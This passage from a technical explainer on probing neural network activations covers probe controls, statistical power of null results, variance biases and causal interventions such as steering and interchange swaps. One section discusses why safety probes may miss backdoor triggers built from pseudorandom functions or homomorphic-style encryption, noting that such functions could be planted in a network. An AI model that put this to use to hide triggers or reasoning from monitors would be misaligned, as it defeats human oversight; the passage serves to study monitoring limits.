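$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component, in descending order. In the example the ceiling is also 0.02, so the two variables explain as much of the variance as they could. The ratio $R^2_{\text{rev}}/C_r$ makes networks with different spreads of variance easier to compare.

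Spectral concentration measures whether the variables line up with the leading components, however much variance those carry. If $u_j$ is a text's or image's coordinate along component $j$, it is the average share of each leading coordinate that a linear function of the variables explains:

$$SC = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} R^2(u_j \mid z)$$

The remaining measurement is transfer, which means training a probe under one condition and testing it under another in which the variables have the same meaning.

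### The simulation and SVG-World

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measurements on a network whose variables they controlled. They drew two numbers between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the results to a small MLP. Some MLPs kept their random weights. Others learned to report the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 1,024 activations, the results were:

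| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The random network's forward R² was already close to 1 with about 100 activations. Weight decay probably makes a difference because a readout needs large weights to recover a variable from a low-variance direction. Penalising large weights pushes the variables towards higher-variance directions. Spectral concentration worked less well at this width, where the random network scored 0.71 and the trained networks scored close to 1.

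The main experiment used DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without labels, on a set of drawn scenes called SVG-World. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the 12 variables are their horizontal positions and depths. The same layouts exist in two visual styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with 10,000 images each. The probes received 768 activations per image.

| Measurement | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
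|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the reverse ceiling (AquaWorld) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The probe's settings caused half of the random network's apparent failure. The random network's activations vary much less than the trained network's, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, but ridge regression with a fixed penalty shrinks those weights. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66.

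Other baselines scored even higher. An untrained ResNet-50 reached a forward R² of 0.95, slightly above the trained version's 0.93. A linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995. The positions were therefore more linearly readable in the image itself than in DINOv3, so DINOv3's 0.91 alone is not evidence that training made them readable.

The reverse measurements separate trained from untrained transformers much better. All six trained transformers tested on SVG-World had a reverse R² 0.145 to 0.235 higher than their untrained versions. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, trained networks reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling and untrained ones 0.07 to 0.11. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had a higher forward R² but a lower reverse R², so a model can have a better probe score even when the variables play a smaller role in it.

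Most of the probe's accuracy was specific to the style it was trained on. With activations averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the network with random weights. The researchers stress that the trained network still scored higher. But on the activations used in the table, its R² across styles was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, even after they rescaled the predictions to suit the new style. Text probes have similar trouble with unfamiliar data.

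### What the reverse measurements miss

A low reverse score shows only that the chosen variables do not linearly explain most of the layer's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a variable on a curve, on a rarely active direction or on a direction with little variance can score low even if the network represents it faithfully. This seriously limits the score's use for language models, which have to represent far more than any short list of variables. For a single yes/no variable, such as whether a sentence is true, we should expect a reverse R² near zero even if a clean direction encodes it.

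High scores can also mislead, because an untrained network can get one. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple images of one object, untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.67 and the trained version had 0.11. The object's size, position and colours account for most of the variation in the pixels, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. The comparison can also depend on how the experimenter encodes the variables. Across three such benchmarks and two transformers, changing the encoding changed whether the trained or untrained version scored higher in two of six cases.

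The researchers haven't yet applied these measurements to language models. They predict that probe directions from layers with low scores will work on familiar data but fail when conditions change, though this is also untested. For now, reverse predictivity is most useful for testing claims that a network organises its activations around a known set of variables, such as the squares of a game board.

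### Controls to expect beside a probe score

Which controls a probing result needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| Training made the variable readable | The same probe on random weights and on the raw input, with its penalty tuned separately for each |
| The probe didn't memorise the answer | A control task that keeps the likeliest shortcut, or scores at several training-set sizes |
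| The variables dominate the layer | Reverse R² with its ceiling, spectral concentration and the same measurements on random weights |
| The direction isn't specific to one dataset | A test under changed conditions, without retraining the probe |

Random weights are worth including even when the experimenter intervenes on the activations, because sufficiently flexible maps can fit untrained models there too.

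All of these controls compare scores, so the difference has to be larger than the noise. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) suggest running a small pilot, treating half the observed difference as the tolerable error, and then collecting enough data to stay within it. For an error of 0.05 in accuracy with 4,096 activations, they calculate that about 40,000 training examples are enough. But they mistakenly count the possible settings of a probe with 4,097 32-bit weights as $2^{32} \times 4097$ instead of $2^{32 \times 4097}$. With the correct count, their formula gives about 73 million examples, a bound far too conservative to be useful.

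Their practical check, which doesn't depend on that formula, is to train both probes with several random seeds, draw many samples from the test data, and count how often the difference is statistically significant. They look for at least 80%. Selectivity needs particular care because it is a difference between two noisy scores. Their bound on its error is twice as wide as for a single accuracy, so reaching the same precision would take about four times as much data.

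## What does a failed probe show?

A null result is a probe score that a statistical test can't distinguish from guessing. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't track the variable, but four other explanations fit the same score:

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The experimenter probed the wrong layer or token | Repeat the probe at other layers and token positions |
| Too few inputs carry the variable | Count them and work out the highest score that the data allow |
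| The sample is too small | Calculate how often the test would detect an effect of a stated size |
| The format is outside the probe's reach | Try new labels, a quadratic probe or a small MLP |
| The variable is absent | Test the other four explanations and see what remains |

Activations preserve practically all the information in the input, so a variable that the input determines can be "absent" only in the sense that the model hasn't computed it in any form that a simple readout could use.

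### The wrong layer or token

When a probe fails, it makes sense to first repeat it elsewhere in the model, because this takes little effort. In a decoder-only transformer, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. For example, in the sentence "The man works as a carpenter", no probe at the word "The" can detect that the sentence is about a man.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) averaged the activations over the whole sentence instead of choosing a token. They probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for the gender, race, religion and age of the person in a sentence. When 30% of the sentences contained a word that gave the answer, the last layer was never the best, and switching from it to the best layer raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.06. In five of the eight combinations of model and variable, the best layer was the first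 or second.

Early layers are a plausible place to find variables that a single word determines. Variables that take more computation probably become readable later, so we can't infer from this result where to look for them. A scan across layers also involves many tests, each of which could give a false positive. If a probe fails at thirty layers and succeeds at one, the experimenter should confirm the success on new data.

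### Too few informative inputs

Even at the right layer, a probe's score depends on the share of inputs that carry the variable, which Hai and Li call the purity, $\alpha$. Suppose an auditor labels sentences by the gender of the person they describe, but only 30% of them contain a word such as "man" or "woman". If the other sentences give no clue, no probe can do better than guessing on them.

Their theory treats the informative inputs as two clusters of activations, one for each class, with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. The uninformative inputs form another cluster halfway between. The separation $s$ is the distance between the averages of the two classes, in standard deviations along the direction that best tells them apart:

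$$s^2 = (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread within a cluster.

AUC compares a random positive case with a random negative one. With probability $\alpha^2$, both are informative and their scores differ by $s$ on average. With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, only one is informative and the average difference is $s/2$. Otherwise neither is, and the comparison is a coin flip. The highest possible AUC is therefore

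$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Hai and Li call this the purity law. At a purity of 1, it gives 0.76 for $s = 1$ and 0.998 for $s = 4$.

If the separation is perfect, both $\Phi$ terms equal 1. At a purity of 0.3, the ceiling is then

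$$0.3^2 + 2(0.3)(0.7) + \frac{0.7^2}{2} = 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755$$

At a purity of 0.1 it is 0.595. An auditor who gets 0.70 at a purity of 0.3 might conclude that the model tracks gender only weakly, even though a perfect probe would have scored just 0.755.

Hai and Li checked the law on six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the same four variables. They generated template sentences with words such as "man" and "woman", and matching sentences with "person" or "individual", which they labelled at random. When every sentence was informative, all 24 combinations of model and variable had an AUC of 1.000, with separations between 8 and 40. At a purity of 0.3, with 300 sentences, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. For the median combination, the law's average error over nine levels of purity was 0.015.

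This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because with separations that large the law is practically the same as $\tfrac12 + \alpha(2-\alpha)/2$. That ceiling depends only on the share of random labels, not on anything about the model.

Real text also rarely splits cleanly into informative and uninformative inputs. A sentence about a nurse may contain no gendered word, but job stereotypes still affect the activations. When Hai and Li applied their gender probes to such sentences, the scores predicted the job's stereotypical gender with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. If the labels in a real corpus follow the stereotypes, an auditor who counts gendered words will underestimate the purity and set the ceiling too low.

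### Too small a sample

On data without any signal, the AUC still varies around 0.5 by chance. For $n$ held-out inputs, half of them positive, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n+1}{3n^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

With 300 held-out inputs, the standard error of the AUC at chance level is about 0.033, so a probe's AUC must exceed 0.555 to pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The test's power is its chance of detecting a variable that is there.

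For a given false-positive rate and power, Hai and Li derive the lowest purity at which a test can work:

$$\alpha^*(n) \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the false-positive rate, $1-\gamma$ is the power, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the sum in brackets is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. With $s = 1$, the threshold is 29% for 300 held-out inputs and 15% for 1,200, since halving the threshold takes four times as many inputs.

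The formula has three limits. First, it holds only when the signal is weak, which requires a small $s$. With $s = 10$ and 300 held-out inputs, it gives a threshold of 3%, but the exact purity law gives about 9%. Above a separation of about 6, the threshold hardly depends on $s$, because the remaining difficulty comes from the uninformative inputs. Second, $n$ counts only the inputs used to score the probe, so training it takes more data. Third, the formula assumes the best possible linear probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed a purity about 2 to 2.5 times as high as the formula gives.

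An experimenter who uses the threshold also has to choose the smallest separation $s$ worth detecting. Template sentences are a poor guide to this choice, because $s$ fell by roughly half on average when a language model paraphrased them. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

The false-positive rate needs checking too. Many papers use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others, and repeat it with several random splits. The repeats aren't independent, because they use the same data. When Hai and Li treated five repeats as independent, 22% to 37% of their tests on pure noise gave false positives, instead of the intended 5%. They recommend multiplying $\sigma_0$ by 1.4 for cross-validated scores, or using a single held-out set, for which the formula is exact.

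Examples can also be scarce in just one part of a variable's range. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) ran image models on satellite pictures of tropical cyclones and used linear probes to try to read the central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, from the activations. Most cyclones in such data have pressures near 1,000 hPa, so a probe can do well on average while failing on storms below 980 hPa. They found this failure in the leading image models. One possible cause is that intense storms are rare. Another is that two intense storms with different pressures, such as 905 and 915 hPa, can look almost identical. The researchers don't claim that nonlinear probes would fail as well.

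### When a nonlinear probe is worth its cost

If the layer, the purity and the sample size are all adequate, the format is the next suspect. Hai and Li treat one aspect of it, the curvature $\kappa$ of the surface on which the activations lie. Suppose the two clusters lie on a sphere of radius $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, a distance $r$ apart along its surface. A linear probe benefits only from the straight-line distance between them:

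$$c = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}\,r}{2}\right) \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

On a sphere of radius 0.5, opposite points are 1.57 apart along the surface but only 1 apart in a straight line. If two clusters are centred on those points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a linear probe can reach an AUC of at most about 0.92. It could reach 0.99 if the clusters were 1.57 apart on a flat surface.

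In Hai and Li's simulations, a probe that followed the surface could not recover the difference. A classifier given the true sphere and the true cluster centres scored 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe. The noise moved points in every direction, so it blurred their positions along the sphere's surface as well as pushing them off it.

Nonlinear probes did worse on the language models. Hai and Li compared a linear probe with two nonlinear ones, an MLP with 64 hidden units and a support vector machine (SVM) that classified inputs by their similarity to training examples. They ran each probe on 300 sentences for every combination of six models, four variables and three levels of purity.

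| Probe | Variable detected, out of 72 | Median change in AUC from the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 69 | – |
| MLP | 53 | −0.015 |
| SVM | 46 | −0.068 |

The extra flexibility lets a probe fit chance patterns in the training data. For a layer with 768 activations, a linear probe has 769 adjustable numbers and this MLP has about 49,000. Each probe had 240 training sentences, and at a purity of 0.1 only about 24 carried the variable.

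However, the comparison left the nonlinear probes almost no room to improve, because a linear probe already reads these variables perfectly when every sentence is informative. The table therefore shows the drawbacks of flexibility but little about its benefits. The MLP's largest gain was 0.035, for religion in BERT. Three of its four gains above 0.005 were in BERT, where the linear probes also fell furthest below the purity law's ceiling. Hai and Li therefore suggest trying a nonlinear probe only where the linear one falls measurably short of that ceiling.

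The country feature in BlueDot's puzzle is a much clearer case, since an MLP could read it and a linear probe couldn't. This is consistent with Hai and Li's proof that no probe of any kind can beat the purity law. Their proof assumes two clusters of equal shape with the uninformative inputs halfway between, and the best possible classifier for such data is linear. When one class surrounds the other, the two averages nearly coincide, so $s$ is close to zero and the law predicts an AUC near 0.5 for any sample size. We can't use the theory to estimate how likely such formats are, because its assumptions exclude them.

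It makes sense to start with a linear probe trained on enough data, then try a small nonlinear probe, such as a rank-1 quadratic, if the linear one falls short.

### How far a null result should move us

Hai and Li recommend that auditors report a null result below the detection threshold as "underpowered", not as "unbiased". Bayes' rule tells us how much a null result counts on either side of the threshold:

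$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{(1-\delta)\,P(\text{absent})}{(1-\delta)\,P(\text{absent}) + (1-\text{power})\,P(\text{present})}$$

Suppose that before the test we think it equally likely that the variable is present or absent, and that the false-positive rate is 5%. With 40% power, a null result raises the probability of absence from 50% to only 61%:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5} \approx 0.61$$

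With 95% power, a null result raises the probability that the variable is absent to 95%. For a variable with $s = 1$ and a purity of 0.3, the best possible linear probe has about 40% power on 100 held-out inputs and 95% on 550. The score may be the same in both cases, so readers can't judge a null result without knowing the purity and the sample size.

The prior probability matters as much as the power. If a model performs a task that seems to require the variable, we might give absence only a 10% chance before probing:

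| Power | Chance of absence after a null, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 61% | 15% |
| 80% | 83% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 68% |

The power in this calculation has to be averaged over every format the variable might have. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the variable, if present, has a format that a linear probe can't read, so that the probe detects it only by false alarm, 5% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the overall power is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, and a null result can't raise the probability of absence from 50% to more than 83%. The 20% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure. But once power is close to its maximum for a given probe, a null result can be made much stronger only by changing the probe, not by collecting more data.

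The same reasoning applies to a probe used as an alarm on single inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines the quality of such a probe as its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is zero for random guessing. Sensitivity is the chance that the probe flags an input it should flag, and specificity is the chance that it leaves any other input unflagged.

This single number isn't enough to interpret a null result. A probe with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.40 has a quality of 0.35, the same as a probe with a specificity of 0.40 and a sensitivity of 0.95. But a negative result from the first probe multiplies the odds that the variable is absent by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while one from the second multiplies them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. How much we can rely on a negative result therefore depends mainly on the probe's sensitivity.

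### Variables that take up little of the variance

Some methods that don't use labels can miss a variable even when a model has learned it perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs to compute two variables from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy variable was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks always got both right on held-out data, and they computed both using weighted sums of the last hidden layer.

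Nevertheless, the easy variable explains over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, while the hard one explains only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). These shares are the reverse R² described earlier, computed for each variable separately. The network still uses the hard variable, since adding or subtracting its direction in the 2024 experiment flipped the network's answer to the hard question without affecting its answer to the easy one.

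Methods that treat variance as a sign of importance can easily overlook the hard variable:

- A plot of the first two principal components shows two clear clusters for the easy variable and no visible pattern for the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly. The hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. With more easy variables, the hard one moved to even later components.
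- Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both. Networks trained only on hard questions could look less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones.
- Regressions that predict a network's activations from another network or from a list of variables can also score well while missing the hard variable, because it contributes so little to the total.

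Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders has the same bias, which could be one reason the autoencoders recovered so few of the board-state features in Othello-GPT.

A supervised probe has an advantage because its labels identify the relevant differences. Its performance is limited by the separation $s$, which is the distance between the classes relative to the noise along the same direction. If the distance and the noise both shrink by half, the variance along that direction falls to a quarter, but $s$ stays the same. In the experiment, the network's output step is a linear readout that answers the hard question perfectly, so a linear probe with the same weights would also succeed.

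Training may still fail to find those weights if the penalty on large weights is too strong, as it was for the untrained DINOv3 network. An experimenter who gets a null result should therefore try several penalties. Probing the full activations instead of only their leading components also helps.

Several things affect how much variance a variable gets. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. They think part of the remaining gap arises because a network can build a nonlinear variable from different intermediate steps, which spreads the variable over more directions. In transformers, answers that came earlier in the output also tended to get more variance.

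Variables that were true for 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were true for 50%. This is partly because a yes/no variable that is true with probability $p$ and shifts the activations by a fixed vector adds variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the rare variable and 0.25 for the common one. A rare variable is also true for few inputs, so it may be hard both to notice in a plot and to detect with a probe.

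The bias towards easy variables isn't universal. In one set of experiments on ResNet image classifiers, shape took up more variance than colour, although the models learned colour faster. Small MLPs trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout ended up slightly favouring the hard variable. We therefore can't estimate how much variance a variable takes up from its difficulty alone.

### Could a variable be unreadable to every practical probe?

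Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of a system using a variable that probes can't find. It lets a system compute on data without decrypting them. Each step turns encrypted numbers into another encrypted number, which decrypts to the result of performing the step on the original data. Lampinen and colleagues use this to show that a system can compute with a variable at every step without ever storing it in a readable format. Someone who had all the intermediate values but no key would get null results from every practical probe, and would be wrong to conclude that the system doesn't use the variable.

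Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, makes a related argument about inputs that trigger unwanted behaviour. It relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to assign outputs to inputs. No efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish these outputs from coin flips. Suppose such a function determines which inputs are triggers. The proof then goes as follows:

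1. Assume that an efficient probe learns from examples to predict triggers, and is right noticeably more than half the time on new inputs.
2. Give the probe new inputs, and compare its predictions with the outputs of an unknown function, which is either pseudorandom or truly random.
3. If the function is truly random, the probe is right half the time. If it is pseudorandom, the probe does better.
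4. The probe's score therefore reveals which kind of function it is. That contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such probe exists.

The proof covers only probes that learn from inputs and labels, without access to anything the network computed with the key. Haralambiev extends it to probes on activations, arguing that a network can compute its activations efficiently from the input, but this extension doesn't hold in general. The network needs the key to compute the function, so its weights must contain the key, and its activations can contain results that nobody could compute without the key. For example, one activation could be the function's output, which a linear probe would read perfectly.

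If the trigger changes the model's output, there is another reason to doubt the extension. The last step of a language model is linear, so by then the variable that directly controls the output must be readable enough for a linear step to use. A probe might still fail at every earlier layer, and a homomorphic scheme could keep intermediate variables encrypted until then.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything this extreme. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits push trained networks towards simpler formats. The pseudorandomness argument also applies to training, because gradient descent can't learn a function from examples if no efficient algorithm can. Somebody could still plant such a function in a network, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* cites a construction of that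 kind. Training might also arrive at an equally complicated function that nobody chose in advance, and Haralambiev calls this an empirical question.

In milder and more realistic cases, training pressure can make a variable unreadable to linear probes without removing it. If the model's next layer can still use the variable, a nonlinear probe of similar size to that layer could in principle read it too. But an MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, and the MLP probe with only 64 already did worse than a linear one on 300 sentences. For most null results, the practical obstacle is therefore more likely to be a shortage of labelled data than anything like encryption.

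## Does the model use the variable that a probe reads?

A probe can perfectly read a variable that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a small network chooses between "is" and "are" after a noun, and one of its layers has two activations. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The second, $h_2$, is 1 for nouns that end in "s" and −1 for the rest. The next step of the network uses only $h_1$, and outputs "are" if it is positive.

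A linear probe for the ending has an AUC of 1. Suppose half of the nouns are plural, 90% of the plurals end in "s" (like "keys" but not "children"), and 90% of the singulars don't (like "key" but not "bus"). Then $h_2$ predicts the network's choice of verb 90% of the time. But no change to $h_2$ can alter the verb. The ending correlates with the verb because both depend on the noun.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Any language model can be given one extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The neuron doesn't change the model's outputs on any input, yet a probe can read gender from it without error. By-products in real models are less clear-cut, because a direction that plays no part in one task may matter in another.

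### When does a model represent something?

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
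- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can get the property wrong.

In the toy network, $h_2$ meets the first condition for the noun's ending but not the second. For plurality, $h_1$ can meet all three. If $h_1$ were 1 for "news", the network would write "the news are", and we could explain the mistake by saying that it represented "news" as plural.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this list is necessary. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a long tradition in which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, a successful probe is already evidence of representation. But activations preserve practically everything about the input, so the view implies that a language model represents nearly every property of its prompt. The simplest version of the view, in which representing something always means carrying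 information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, also makes misrepresentation impossible, because information in that sense must be true.

The requirement that a representation can be wrong is more controversial than the requirement that the model uses it. Harding includes the possibility of error because representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation can leave error out. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), also find the condition redundant for their purpose, which is to determine when a model has something like beliefs. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They add that use is hard to check for beliefs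 because nobody knows the overall algorithm a model would use to turn beliefs into answers.

The error condition has a further difficulty, which Geiger and his co-authors illustrate with a network that classifies pairs of things as the same or different. Suppose it wrongly classifies one pair as the same. We could say that it computes sameness and misrepresents this pair, or that it computes "the same, or this particular pair", which fits its behaviour perfectly and involves no error. We can call the output a mistake only if we prefer the first description, which is simpler but fits slightly less well. Geiger and his co-authors suggest that simpler descriptions may predict more, which seems a good enough reason to prefer them in practice.

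Testing for use is less a matter of interpretation, because it requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### Removing a direction

The simplest change is to delete the direction that a probe reads. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights, the new activations are

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

One deletion is rarely enough, because other directions may also predict the variable. Amnesic probing, a method that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, therefore repeats it:

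1. Train a linear probe for the variable and delete its direction from the activations.
2. Train another probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and continue until linear probes do no better than guessing.
3. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how much its output changes.
4. Delete the same number of random directions for comparison, since any deletion can do some damage.

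If deleting the directions harms the output more than random deletions do, the model depends on something in those directions, but not necessarily on the variable. In the toy network, a probe can still predict the noun's ending from $h_1$ with 90% accuracy after $h_2$ is deleted. The next round therefore deletes $h_1$ as well, and the network then outputs "is" for every noun. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network chose verbs by their nouns' endings. Using equal numbers of nouns like "keys", "children", "bus" and "key" would prevent this, because plurality would no longer predict the ending and the procedure would stop after one round.

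An unchanged output is evidence that the model doesn't use the variable, but it isn't conclusive. The deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, so a copy in another format may survive. Language models can also compensate for deleted parts, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out, so a part that the model normally uses may seem unnecessary.

### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of deleting one:

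$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ may come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations of two classes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence the output, but the variable may not do so when the model runs normally.

The toy network shows why. The average activations are $(0.8, 1)$ for nouns that end in "s", since most of them are plural, and $(-0.8, -1)$ for the others. Adding the difference, $(1.6, 2)$, to the activations for "key" turns $(-1, -1)$ into $(0.6, 1)$, and the verb changes to "are". An experimenter who meant to change only the ending has also changed the plurality.

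A strong push can also produce activations that no real input would, and it can affect unrelated behaviour. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured the effect on unrelated behaviour as the change in a model's next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. Dividing the gain in the target token's probability by this change gives the push's efficiency. For continuing sequences such as the days of the week in Gemma 2 2B, efficiency was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13, the middle layer that people often choose by default. A failed push at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

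### Swapping a value between inputs

An interchange intervention takes its new value from another real input, so there is no strength to choose. It also tests a more specific claim, namely that the model behaves like a particular algorithm. Two-digit addition is an example:

1. Write down the algorithm. Here it adds the ones digits, sets a "carry" variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens.
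2. Choose a base input, such as 27 + 64, and a source input, such as 18 + 11. The carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source.
3. Run the model on both and save the activations at one layer and token.
4. In the base run, replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from the source run.
5. Let the base run continue. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

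Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Step 4 requires knowing which part of the activations to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this from examples. It rotates the activations with a matrix $R$, swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

$$h' = R^\top \begin{bmatrix} (R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1:k} \\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1:d} \end{bmatrix}$$

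Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures how often they match on new pairs.

High accuracy is better evidence than a successful push, because the output has to change in the right way for many combinations of inputs. But the search for $R$ uses the model's outputs, so it can connect two directions that the model keeps separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Take a model with the inert gender neuron, and suppose that every subject is singular. The first activation sets the verb's number and is −0.5 for all these sentences, with "are" as the output above zero. The second is the neuron, at −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". For a single direction $u$, the swap is

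$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (u^\top h_{\text{source}} - u^\top h_{\text{base}})\,u$$

With $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, swapping the component along $u$ from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence turns $(-0.5, -1)$ into $(0.5, 0)$, so the verb becomes "are". The reverse swap gives $(-1.5, 0)$, and the verb stays "is". These results make the subject's gender seem to control the verb's number, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

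The group produced this absurd result in Pythia 1B, an ordinary language model with no added neuron. Their method, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS.

Rotations alone had failed to find the carry variable, which researchers had considered a plausible part of how Llama 3.1 8B adds, but the more flexible map found it. Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while accuracy after deleting two random dimensions averaged 99.12%. The model can therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. The same kind of map could also make the carry add or subtract numbers other than 10, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

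*Parasite Features* also proposes a way to recognise such cases. The group moved activations to many points in the plane and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations of each class, singular or plural, already lay in the region that produces that class's output. For the parasites, both classes lay in a region where the output doesn't change, and the direction separating them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

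Researchers still disagree about when such a combination is misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps can create an illusion by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a swap isn't flawed just because it involves such directions. This is a fair objection to rejecting all such swaps, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the gender result.

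### Steering where decoders fail

In the cases so far, a probe reads something that the model doesn't use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the reverse. The study tested six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, which made 72 pairs of task and model. For each pair, Nadaf took the average activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf then added the resulting steering vector to the model's activations on prompts without examples and checked whether the model gave the right answer.

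To look for the answer inside the unsteered model, he started with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U + b_U$$

$\mathrm{LayerNorm}$ is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is its output matrix, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ contains the token scores. The lens needs no training, so the decoder can't have learned the task. But the lens can fail if a layer stores the answer in different coordinates from the last layer.

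The tuned lens, which adds a trained map for each layer, is meant to correct this. Nadaf used a restricted version,

$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

which rescales and shifts each activation separately (the symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). He trained it to predict the last layer's activations. The usual tuned lens has a full matrix and can also mix activations, so his version would miss an answer that had merely been rotated.

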